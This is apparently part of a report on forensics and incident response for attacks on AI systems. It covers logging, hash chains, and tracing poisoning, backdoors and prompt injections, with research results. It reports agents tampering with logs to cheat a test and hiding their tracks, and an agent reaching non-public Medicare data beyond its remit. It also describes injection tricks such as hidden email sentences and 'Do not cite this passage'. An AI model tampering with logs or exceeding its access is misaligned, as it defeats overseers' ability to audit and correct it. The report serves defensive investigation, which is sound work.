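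Isolation can also hide an agent from its owner's security staff. Companies evaluating Cowork found that their monitoring software could not detect activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

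## Records and incident response: what an investigator needs

Exported event logs help an investigator only if somebody decided beforehand what to record in them. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked which artefacts an investigator should collect after an attack on a model and how to collect them, but they didn't answer either question. There are now fairly detailed answers for language models and agents, but predictive models such as the shop's fraud classifier have had less attention.

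### The evidence to keep

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that each log record include the time, the user or machine behind the request, the prompt, the response and the model's version. It also recommends logging retrieved documents, tool calls and a session identifier, so that an investigator can match records from different components. The framework covers language models, retrieval systems and agents. For a fraud classifier, the shop also needs the training data and the model file's hash.

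| Record | What an investigator learns from it | What stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and file hash | Which model gave the answer, and whether it is the file the shop approved | A backdoored file swapped in under the old name |
| Snapshot of the training data, with sources and labels | What the model learned from, and who supplied it | Poisoning, and false labels that create a backdoor |
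| Queries and outputs, including scores | What the attacker sent and got back | Evasion, model extraction and leaks of training data |
| Standing instructions and settings | Which rules the assistant had at the time | An intruder's change to the instructions |
| Retrieved documents, as they read at the time | Which outside text reached the model | An injection or false comment that its author has since deleted |
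| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did | A refund behind a harmless reply |
| Reasoning text, if the model writes any | How the agent came to act | The difference between a planted instruction and the agent's own mistake |
| Identity and session records | Whose account and credentials the attacker used | Stolen credentials, and one attacker behind many accounts |
| Network logs | Which machines a component contacted | Data sent out by code in a model file, and movement to other machines |

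Some attacks are hard to see even with all of this. If a thief splits a purchase between several old accounts, the records are complete but show only ordinary orders, and an investigator can link them only after a cardholder disputes a charge.

How the shop collects evidence depends on where the model runs, as Siva Kumar and colleagues expected. The shop hosts its own assistant, so an engineer can copy the model file. A company that rents a model can keep its own prompts, responses and any version name the provider reports, but the provider holds everything else. The contract should state which records the provider keeps and how quickly it will hand them over.

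Another of the 2020 questions was how to identify the attacker, and the victim's own records may not be enough to do so. In the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

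### Logs that are hard to alter

An intruder or agent that can edit the log can remove the evidence. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to cheat on a test. The shop should therefore have the proxy and the payment software, rather than the assistant, write the records and send them to a separate machine where entries can be added but not changed.

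A hash chain makes later changes visible. The logging software computes a hash for each record r_i from the record itself and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i).

If someone alters record 5,000, its hash and every later hash change. An intruder who controls the logging machine could recompute them all, so the shop should copy the latest hash every hour to an account that this machine cannot change. Someone who breaks in at 3.40 could then rewrite the entries made since 3.00, but if they changed earlier ones, the recomputed chain would no longer match the hash copied at 3.00. With a common 32-byte hash, the chain takes up only 3.2 megabytes a day for 100,000 records.

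The chain does not show that a record was true when the software wrote it. An attacker who controls the serving software could make it log a harmless prompt in place of the real one. The shop can catch some false records by comparing independent logs. If the proxy logged 12 refund requests and the payment software logged 15, three came by another route.

Signed provenance records do a similar job for the model. For each version of the assistant, the shop could record the version of the training code and the hashes of the downloaded model, the training emails and the finished file, then sign the record. If the publisher later announces that one of its models had a backdoor, an engineer can look up every version built from it. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025) announced both the response framework and a CoSAI paper on signing such records. In September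 2026 CoSAI followed that paper with a scale for judging how well an organisation protects its models and data. Its opening example is a team that puts an unsigned model from a public hub into production, with nothing in the pipeline to reject it.

Public documentation rarely supplies the missing information. Appel cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models examined had a model card, the standard summary of a model's purpose and limits. Fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. She proposes adding a section on security, but it would not help an investigator if publishers left it blank.

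### What it costs to keep the records

Storage is cheap for a small company. If the shop keeps 40 kilobytes for each of 500 emails a day and two kilobytes for each of 1,000 orders, it will accumulate about 8 gigabytes a year. Monthly snapshots of the training data might add 6 gigabytes, and four versions of the assistant's model might add 64 gigabytes. At three cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's records would cost about $28 a year. For a large developer, a billion agent runs at a megabyte each would fill a petabyte and cost $30,000 a month to store at the same price.

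Privacy is the harder problem for the shop, because its logs would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, which makes them worth stealing. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests logging the prompt text or a redacted version. But redaction can remove the evidence, particularly if the software strips out white text on a white background before saving an email. It might be better to encrypt the full text, give the key to two people and delete the text after a fixed period.

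That period has to be longer than the time it takes to discover an attack. Card disputes can arrive months after an order, so 30 days would be too short for the fraud classifier.

The shop can delete emails without breaking the hash chain if it stores each email separately and puts only its hash in the log. It should add a random number to each email before hashing and delete that number when it deletes the email. Otherwise someone could guess a short message and use the hash to confirm the guess.

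### A response, step by step

Suppose the shop has not yet built its check against returned goods. A nightly comparison of refunds with returns turns up 40 refunds, worth $3,200, for goods that nobody sent back. This detection step depends on a business record because none of the assistant's replies looked odd.

The engineers next determine the extent of the attack. They search the log for the emails that preceded the 40 refunds and find the same hidden sentence in all of them, and in 15 other emails that did not produce a refund. They then list everything the assistant could reach in those 55 sessions, including the order records its tokens gave access to, and check the tool calls and network logs for anything else the thief obtained.

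CoSAI advises copying the evidence before containing the attack, but the shop should not wait for a backup to finish while false refunds go out. Switching off the refund tool stops the loss and erases nothing, whereas resetting an agent's memory or deleting its container may remove the planted instruction. The engineers can therefore switch off the tool at once, then copy the emails, help pages, logs and model file before cleaning up. They should hash each copy and record who handled it, in case the matter reaches a court.

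To find the cause, an engineer can replay one of the emails to an isolated copy of the assistant. One replay proves little, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. CoSAI wants the original output kept for the same reason. Suppose the email obtains a refund in 14 of 50 replays, and in none of 50 without the hidden sentence. The sentence is then almost certainly responsible, although the email without it could still obtain a refund up to about 6% of the time. Poisoned training data is much harder to trace this way, because removing a suspect record means training the model again.

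Investigators increasingly use language models to read logs. The logs contain the attacker's text, so an injection that worked on the assistant may also work on the model reading the logs. CoSAI recommends running such tools in a sandbox.

The repair here is the check against returned goods. The engineers test it with the 55 emails and some new attacks, then switch the refund tool back on and watch refunds more closely for a few weeks. The shop also has to notify anyone affected. The thief's emails affected only the shop's money, but if a reply had disclosed a customer's address, that customer would need to know.

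### Repairing a model

The same sequence is harder when the fault lies in the model. With ordinary software, a programmer corrects the faulty lines without changing the rest of the program, and the vendor distributes the patch, often on a fixed day such as Microsoft's monthly Patch Tuesday. A trained model has no faulty line to correct, and retraining it changes decisions throughout, including ones that were right.

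Retraining may not remove the weakness either. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite research on transferability, which found that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. If the shop retrains its classifier on nearly the same orders, the thief's old trick may still work.

Rolling back is quicker but requires a version from before the attack. If a fraud ring began placing its cheap orders in March and the shop discovers this in September, the last clean model dates from February. That model was not trained on the frauds of the following six months, and any evasion the shop has fixed since then will work again.

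The shop could instead remove the ring's orders and retrain on the rest. This keeps what the model learned from newer orders, but it works only if the training snapshots show which orders went into which model. CoSAI makes a related point about users' inputs, which may end up in later training data. If the engineers cannot identify all the ring's orders, it is safer to go back to February's data and add only orders that staff have checked.

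### The Medicare data portal

Notification can fail even when the records exist. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

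| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
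| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it still had records of the run. But nobody had noticed the agent's behaviour at the time. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to write to the agency. The European Union's code of practice, which the company has signed, gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

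The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours. A phone call to the agency's security staff would probably have saved that time, a small part of the total delay. The shop has a similar weakness, because its support assistant would be the first to read a warning that a researcher emailed to the support address.

The published records are not enough to establish what the agent did. In its email, OpenAI described a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and said the agent had read parts of program files and created a small test file. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found from archived code that the portal sent visitors to an entry point that required no login. Both accounts may be true, since a visitor could use that entry point and then do something the portal's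 owner never meant to allow. The agent's activity logs could resolve this, but neither side had released them by 25 September.

The missing logs also matter for the reassurance given to patients. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". OpenAI's review also found no evidence of access to patients' records. Outsiders cannot judge how reliable these statements are without knowing what the logs covered.

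Other incidents also came to light late. In September OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company disclosed four more cases a month later, including two it rated "critical" that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months.

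### Published guidance

CoSAI's framework is the most useful current guide for an engineer deciding what to log. It follows NIST's general incident response guide and adds measures for each kind of system, such as quarantining a data source or disabling an agent's tools. It gives less guidance on which measures matter most, and a small company could not carry out everything in its tables.

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who know little about generative AI. It helps them tell an AI incident from a conventional one by going through the system layer by layer. This is a sensible first step because an unexplained refund could come from a hidden instruction to the model, a stolen staff password or a bug in the payment software.

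Government guidance is more general. A January 2025 playbook from the US agency CISA deals mainly with how companies and government can voluntarily share information about AI incidents. The Japan AISI, a government AI safety institute, has a framework for extending existing response plans. It covers whether staff can observe a system well enough to find a cause and control it well enough to contain one part. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* summarises Australian advice to log what agents do, audit it and make someone accountable. NIST has outlined plans to update its response practices for attacks on AI.

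It is unclear whether any of these documents shortens incident response. Evaluations of such frameworks have relied on simulated scenarios and expert opinion, and no published study appears to have timed teams with and without the guidance. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises and technical drills that measure response times, which at least let an organisation compare its response times with its earlier ones.

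The shop could run a drill with little effort. Someone plants a harmless injected email among a month's messages, and an engineer who has seen only the resulting refund has to find it. If the search takes all day because the refund record has no session identifier, the shop knows to add one.

### Independent investigation of agents

When an agent does damage without an outside attacker, as in the Medicare case, the investigator also has to explain why the model behaved as it did. Public incident databases are little help because they depend on voluntary reports and usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, August 2025).

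After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, proposed that developers systematically log incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions and investigate the worst in depth, The Decoder reports. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them. METR had already documented 44 such incidents involving agents from major developers, and in some of them the agents tried to cover their tracks.

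An investigator would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. The investigator would then look for the cause in training, such as reinforcement learning runs that rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove that cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial investigations to make the basic facts public sooner.

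This requires more than logs. The investigators need to run the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally they would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This is the same test as replaying the shop's email without its hidden sentence, but far more expensive.

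OpenAI gave outside researchers some of this access after the Hugging Face intrusion. Redwood Research, which investigated together with METR, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and METR (2026) notes that the company redacted some figures to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators could not query it to test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

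## Tracing a failure to poisoned data, a backdoor or an injected instruction

Investigators who have the records and can still run the model can trace a wrong output back to the data or text that caused it. This process, called traceback, aims to find the smallest set of training examples, retrieved passages or pieces of input text without which the model would not have gone wrong. The obvious method is to remove suspected items one at a time and rerun the model, but this fails if an attacker has planted several copies of the same item. It is also slow for training data, because each removal requires training a new model.

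### Discarding innocent training data

A single poisoned example usually has little effect on a neural network, so Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, search for groups of examples that act together. When they tried an older technique that estimates each example's influence separately, its precision and recall were below 69% on a small image dataset. On a dataset of 1.3 million images, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

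Their program first calculates how forgetting each training example would change the model's final layer. It groups the examples into two clusters by the similarity of these effects, then tests each cluster by unlearning. This means training the model a little further so that it gives every class the same probability on the cluster's examples but keeps its answers on all the others. The result approximates a model never trained on the cluster, without training one from scratch.

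Let F be the original model, F⁻ the model after unlearning, x the input that went wrong and y the wrong answer. The loss ℓ is low when a model is confident in y. The program treats a cluster as innocent if

ℓ(F⁻(x), y) ≤ ℓ(F(x), y),

which means that the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer without the cluster as with it. The program discards the innocent cluster, divides the remaining examples again and repeats the test. When it can discard nothing more, the examples left over are the suspected poison.

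In one backdoor test, the average loss was 0.09, or about 91% confidence in the wrong answer. Unlearning a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, or 98% confidence, because poison then made up a larger share of what the model had learned. Unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence.

Shan and colleagues tried the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong outputs for each. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were really poisoned, ranged from 98.4% to 99.8%. Recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method found, ranged from 96.8% to 99.9%. In a test with 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, the method missed about 55 poisoned images and flagged about 25 clean ones. The poisoned examples it missed may contribute little to the attack. In the test with the second-lowest recall, removing the missed examples from the training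 data reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random.

The running time on one graphics processor ranged from two minutes for 762 photographs to about three and a half hours for 2.6 million. The test most like the shop's fraud classifier used 600,000 computer programs, each described by 2,351 features, and took 58 minutes. The method needs a neural network's gradients, so it would not work directly on a classifier made of decision trees. But decision trees are usually quick to train, so the shop could retrain its classifier without a suspect group, such as all the orders one contractor labelled, and check whether the fraudulent order still gets through.

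The investigator needs the complete training data, the model and the exact input that went wrong. The method also assumes that the attacker poisoned no more than half the data and did not edit the model's parameters directly, because such an edit leaves no poisoned examples to find. If unlearning each of the first two clusters in turn changes the wrong answer, the program can discard neither, so it stops and attributes the error to something other than poisoning. It did this correctly for all 2,000 evasion attacks and 500 ordinary mistakes in the tests.

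Shan and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who expects the investigation. When they made poisoned face images resemble innocent ones in their effect on the model, precision fell only to 95.9%, while the attack's success rate dropped from 99.5% to 28.3%. Adding 10,000 harmless images to make the clusters harder to separate reduced precision from 99.8% to 94.1% and the attack's success rate to 21%. (The paper's summary puts the largest loss of precision or recall at less than 4%, which does not match this result.) Trying to avoid detection therefore seems to make the attack much less effective. But the designers of a method may not find the best attack on it, as Nasr and colleagues showed for defences against prompt injection.

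### Tracing bad code and bad participants

Later researchers have applied poison traceback to other kinds of models. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) study models that suggest the next lines of a program. An attacker can publish code that teaches such a model to suggest an insecure line whenever a trigger appears. They argue that clustering fails here because the attacker writes the poisoned code to look harmless. They also argue that companies rarely keep the gradients from training.

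CodeTracer, a system by Gao and colleagues, starts from a bad code suggestion that a user has reported. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour in a way that does not depend on variable names or layout. A second program then ranks the training files by how closely any function in them resembles the bad code. Finally, the language model reads the highest-ranked files and decides which behave in the same unsafe way. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy on ten attacks, including two they designed to evade CodeTracer.

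Most of the tests hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, so a tool that wrongly flagged one clean file in 1,000 would flag 80 clean files alongside the 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer also looks for resemblance and does not use unlearning to test whether a file caused the failure. A file in which a programmer made the same security mistake by accident could therefore match just as well.

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send back only changes to the model, so there is no central training set to search. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, trace a wrong output to the participants who sent the poisoned changes. According to Gao and colleagues, methods of this kind typically require the organiser to store gradients during training.

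### Finding a trigger in captured inputs

If the poison created a backdoor, the investigator also wants to know the trigger, so that the shop can find other orders that used it. Suppose the shop has found 12 fraudulent orders, each with a 20-word gift message, that its classifier accepted with surprisingly low scores. An engineer repeatedly submits one of the orders to an isolated copy of the classifier, leaving out a different word of the message each time. If the score jumps when any of three particular words is missing, and removing any of the other 17 makes no difference, those three are probably the trigger. The other 11 messages should contain them too.

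To confirm this, the engineer adds the phrase to 100 fraudulent orders that the classifier normally holds, and then replaces it with a harmless phrase in the same orders. If 97 orders get through with the suspected phrase and two with the harmless one, the model almost certainly has a backdoor.

Guessing a three-word trigger blindly could take decades, but a captured 20-word message contains only 1,140 combinations of three words in their original order. A program that tested 1,000 combinations a second would finish in about a second. Testing each combination alone also works if the attacker wrote the trigger twice. Removing one word at a time would fail in that case, because the other copy would still activate the backdoor.

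Some tools look for a trigger without a captured input. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and reconstructs a candidate from the model. Shan and colleagues used it for traceback by flagging training examples that activated the network in a similar way to the recovered trigger. This worked on simple image backdoors, with precision between 91.1% and 98.7%. When the trigger was a real pair of glasses or a pattern spread over 128 features of a computer program, Neural Cleanse recovered no trigger, so the traceback found no poison.

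### Recovering a model from memory

All these tests need the model that made the mistake, and its file may be missing. An intruder could replace the shop's classifier with a backdoored copy, wait for the serving software to load it and then put the original file back. The file on disk would have the right hash while the backdoored model, still in memory, kept scoring orders. Georgia Tech, which developed a tool for this problem, says investigators often cannot get a proprietary model without legal action, and that frequent updates make the right version hard to obtain.

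The tool in *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) starts from a memory image, a copy of everything in a machine's working memory at one moment. It searches the Python program's memory for the model's root object and follows the links from there to the names and shapes of the layers. The parameters may not be directly linked to this object, so the tool then searches again for blocks of numbers that fit those names and shapes, as Oygenblik and colleagues illustrate in their slides. It reassembles the model and loads it into a running program, where an investigator can test it for a backdoor.

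Oygenblik and colleagues recovered 30 models from main memory and graphics memory with 100% accuracy. The tests covered three versions of the toolkits TensorFlow and PyTorch, with models for small images, road signs and film reviews. The shop's 16-gigabyte assistant would take much more work to recover than a typical model of this sort. The shop would also have to copy the memory before anyone restarted the server or deleted the container, because either would erase the evidence.

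Newer work addresses two gaps in earlier tools. Those tools recovered a model's mathematics but, according to Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues in *Achieving Zen*, not the program code an investigator needs to reuse the model and examine its internals. On small devices, a compiler may have turned the whole model into machine code, leaving no Python objects to search. Wu, Zou and colleagues, in *NeuroScope*, reconstruct such models by observing the program as it runs. They also used a recovered model to prepare adversarial examples, so the technique could also help an attacker who has stolen a device.

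### Five passages and a wrong refund

When a language model fails, the cause may be in the text it was just given, and an investigator can test a suspected passage without training a model. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to refund an $80 lamp that the customer has not returned. The assistant retrieves five passages from the help pages and refunds the money. Passage 1 is the refund policy, passage 3 gives delivery times and passage 5 explains how to print a return label. Passages 2 and 4 are comments from two different accounts, and both falsely state that the shop refunds anything under $100 without a return.

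An engineer replays the request 100 times with each of several sets of passages. The figures are invented.

| Passages the assistant reads | Refunds in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| All five | 96 |
| All except 1 | 96 |
| All except 2 | 94 |
| All except 3 | 97 |
| All except 4 | 94 |
| All except 5 | 95 |
| All except 2 and 4 | 2 |

Removing any one passage changes the result by no more than two refunds, which could easily be chance. Either of the two comments is enough to obtain the refund, so the cause shows up only when both are removed. An engineer who tested only single removals would conclude that none of the passages mattered and might blame the model.

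Giving the assistant one passage at a time would have exposed both comments, but that test fails when two passages work only as a pair. For example, one comment might state that the code Bluebird marks an item as returned, and another that all lamp orders carry that code. Neither comment would produce a refund alone. An engineer looking for the smallest removal that stops the refunds might therefore delete only one comment and leave the other for the attacker to use again.

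The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, handles both cases. It adds the passages one by one in every possible order and averages how much each passage raises the number of refunds when it arrives. With the two false policy comments, whichever arrives first raises the number from 2 to 94, and the other raises it from 94 to 96. Each comes first half the time, so each scores

(92 + 2) / 2 = 47.

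With the Bluebird pair, whichever comment is included first adds nothing and the second adds 94, so each again scores 47. The three innocent passages score about zero in both cases.

Five passages form only 32 combinations, so the engineer could test them all. Two hundred form more than any computer could try, and even estimating from random samples is slow. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) saves time by scoring groups of passages. It keeps the groups with the highest scores, splits each in half and repeats until every remaining group is a single passage. It measures how likely the model is to produce the original output, which takes less work than counting replays. If the provider hides these probabilities, it compares the wording of the outputs instead.

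The table shows results for 100 documents averaging about 11,000 words, each divided into 100-word passages. Wang's team inserted a malicious instruction five times in each document, and each method had to select five passages.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Try each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Estimate Shapley values by sampling | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
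| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 |

One-at-a-time removal did badly for the same reason as in the shop's example. The best recall was only 0.77, partly because some instructions ran across two passages, so a document often had more than five malicious passages to find. Trying each passage alone was as accurate as TracLLM here and about 100 times faster. But when two planted texts worked only as a pair, trying each passage alone found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. The shop could therefore try each passage alone first and use TracLLM if that doesn't explain the failure.

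Asking a model to name its sources is quick but easy to sabotage. GPT-4o found 88% of the planted passages in one set of questions, but 50% after Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage" to each passage.

An attacker could also plant more texts than TracLLM looks for. In a test with ten copies of an instruction, Wang and colleagues removed the five passages TracLLM flagged and ran it again if the output stayed the same. After an average of 2.1 runs, the attack's success rate had fallen from 79% to 1%. They also prove that an exact version of the search, if allowed to flag enough passages, always finds the malicious texts when any one of them is enough to produce the output or when all of them are necessary, but real attacks can fall between these two cases.

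### Locating the instruction and its copies

TracLLM identifies a passage, but an investigator may need the exact words, for example to search for them in other emails. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds an injected instruction without access to the model that followed it. It first splits the text into segments wherever the meaning of neighbouring words changes sharply. It then finds the shortest run of segments from the start of the text that a detector flags as containing an injection, and marks the last segment in that run. It removes this segment and repeats the search until the detector flags nothing more.

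The attacker may also have added text for the instruction to act on. The detector tends to miss this text because it contains no command, so the program checks what follows each marked segment. If a passage there makes the rest of the document harder for a small language model to predict, the attacker probably added it.

On seven known attacks, the program scored between 0.94 and 0.98 for how closely the words it located matched the words the attacker had inserted, where 1 is a perfect match. On simulated agents that used tools, it scored between 0.81 and 0.96. The attack's success rate against these agents ranged from 0.23 to 0.92, depending on the task, and deleting the located text reduced it to 0.06 or less. A search took 11 seconds on a modest graphics processor and 5.8 seconds on a faster one.

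Jia and colleagues also staged an investigation with reviews of 30 products. For each product, they split an instruction across three malicious reviews and mixed them with seven honest ones. When the detector examined each review separately, it missed 32% of the malicious reviews in one attack and 64% in another. The full search missed 2% and 4%, and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the honest reviews.

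Eight attacks designed to evade the program lowered the overlap score only to between 0.86 and 0.96. However, its detector is a modified version of Data Sentinel, which the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues evaded every time. Jia and colleagues accept that an attack that fools the detector can also evade the search. The program also does little against false information that contains no instruction. It would probably miss the two comments about refunds under $100. TracLLM could find them because it measures a passage's effect rather than its form.

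Even after those two comments are removed from the prompt, the assistant may retrieve a similar one from the help pages. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that searches the whole store of passages. It takes a question and the wrong answer a user reported, and retrieves the five most relevant passages. A language model judges whether each one is meant to produce that answer. The system deletes those that are and retrieves again until the model has cleared five passages. With five planted passages, this takes at least ten judgements, however many passages the store holds.

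Zhang and colleagues collected 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three question sets. The system missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the innocent ones. Their adaptation of Shan's clustering method missed 29.5% to 63.3% of the poisoned passages in two of the attacks. This is weak evidence about the original method, because the adaptation only had a language model sort five passages into two groups.

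Attackers who knew about RAGForensics did slightly better. To mislead the judge, some added a sentence to each planted passage claiming that it would lead to the correct answer, and others added the correct answer itself. At worst, the system missed 4.7% of the poisoned passages. Both tricks used fixed wording, and an attacker who could revise the text after each failure might do better. The system also cannot trace attacks that cause random wrong answers, because it relies on a match between the passage and the reported answer.

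The judge assesses whether a passage encourages the wrong answer, not whether its author meant harm, so a help page with last year's refund policy could look poisoned. After deleting the suspect passages, the investigator should ask the original question again. If the answer is still wrong, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error came from the model, not an attack.

### From the cause to the attacker

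Finding the text or data behind a failure does not identify the person responsible. The shop might use traceback to find 300 cheap orders sent to one warehouse, then use its records to find the 40 accounts that placed them. But some of those accounts may belong to customers whose passwords were stolen. The same problem would arise in the staged investigation of product reviews, where each review led to a user account.

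An attacker could also try to frame an innocent data supplier with an input that makes traceback blame them. Shan and colleagues warn of this attack but leave it for future work. Gao and colleagues assume that users report bad suggestions honestly, which excludes false reports meant to get a competitor's code removed. Shan and colleagues want reliable provenance records and human confirmation before anyone acts on an accusation.

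Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from attacks researchers staged themselves. They knew which examples or passages were malicious, so they could count the ones a method missed. Someone investigating a real attack can check whether the wrong output disappears when suspect examples or passages are removed, but cannot tell how much poison remains. Wang and colleagues did apply TracLLM to one well-known failure, in which Google's AI search summaries recommended glue for pizza sauce, but the source was a joke on Reddit, not an attack.

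For the shop's backdoored classifier, the last step depends on ordinary records. Suppose traceback finds 200 fraudulent orders with false labels in the training data, and the shop kept a hash of the file the contractor delivered and an archived copy that matches it. If the copy contains the same false labels, they were wrong on arrival, and the contractor, one of the contractor's staff or an intruder on the contractor's computer could have changed them. If the copy has the right labels, somebody changed them after delivery, and the shop has to look for the culprit among the people and programs with access to its own training data.

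## How many organisations use these practices, and what the rules require

Many organisations may lack the records needed for traceback. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for their 2020 study and found that most did nothing to secure their models. Researchers have since surveyed more people but have rarely asked about the four practices separately.

### Attacks that practitioners had seen

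Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people in at least 26 countries who worked with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) had seen an AI system circumvented at work, but only five described an attack on a model. Three of the five reported evasion. One said that job seekers flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked, and two described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The other two reported poisoning. In one case, a partner company's staff feared that automation would replace them and sabotaged the training data they were labelling.

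Of the remaining 19 answers, six described data breaches, four described conventional attacks and nine were too vague to classify. At least 2% of respondents had therefore experienced attacks on models, excluding the two doubtful cases, and perhaps 10% had if all nine vague answers concerned such attacks. Even this range may be too low, because in a later answer one respondent mentioned users who tested different comments to learn what triggered a spam filter, then shared their findings. The range could also be too high, because the researchers recruited partly through online groups, including one for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose members probably know more about attacks than most practitioners.

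About half of the respondents (49.6%) thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely, and 17.2% thought it was likely. Respondents also gave their most pressing security challenge before any attack on models appeared in the survey. They mentioned conventional security 35 times and attacks on models 21 times.

The survey listed up to seven protective measures, including documentation and incident response, but the paper does not give the share of organisations using each one. It reports only that organisations had more measures if they had seen a circumvention, expected one, or had used models in production for longer. Organisations may add measures after a circumvention, or those with more measures may notice more circumventions.

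Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for 90 minutes each for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023). Almost none assessed or monitored the threat of attacks on their models. The interviewees measured accuracy, and the few adversarial tests they described were informal, such as offering colleagues a treat if they could break the model.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

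The highest recent figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), in which 64% of organisations said they had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. In the same survey, 40% said they reviewed their tools periodically, so about a quarter presumably checked them only once. The question didn't specify what the process involves, so an organisation could answer yes if it only sent its supplier a questionnaire and never attacked a model.

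An official UK survey gives a much lower figure. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) carried out the fieldwork for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) between August and December 2025. The survey found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of these, or about 7% of all businesses, had security measures to manage its risks. The share among actual users may be higher than 24%, because a business that is only considering AI has little to protect yet. The UK sample also includes very small businesses, whereas the Forum works mainly with large organisations, which probably explains part of the difference between the two surveys.

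*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, too few to narrow this range. Five of them had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. The researchers recruited some of the 12 at a conference in 2023, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. A separate study of 15 students tested whether hacking exercises are a good way to teach poisoning. The two groups answered different questions, which limits any comparison between industry and academia, and neither study measured how many organisations use a given defence.

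The table gives the closest figure for each practice.

| Practice | Closest figure | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | 64% of organisations assess AI tools before deployment (World Economic Forum) | An assessment need not describe an attacker |
| Automated adversarial testing | Nearly all of 21 interviewees did not assess or monitor attacks on models (Mink and colleagues) | Small sample, from 2023 or earlier |
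| Isolation | 26 of 68 users of coding agents ran them in a sandbox (Prasakis) | Covers individuals, a third of whom worked in security |
| Records and incident response | No figure in these surveys | The 2022 survey asked about incident response but reported only the total number of measures |

### Barriers to adoption

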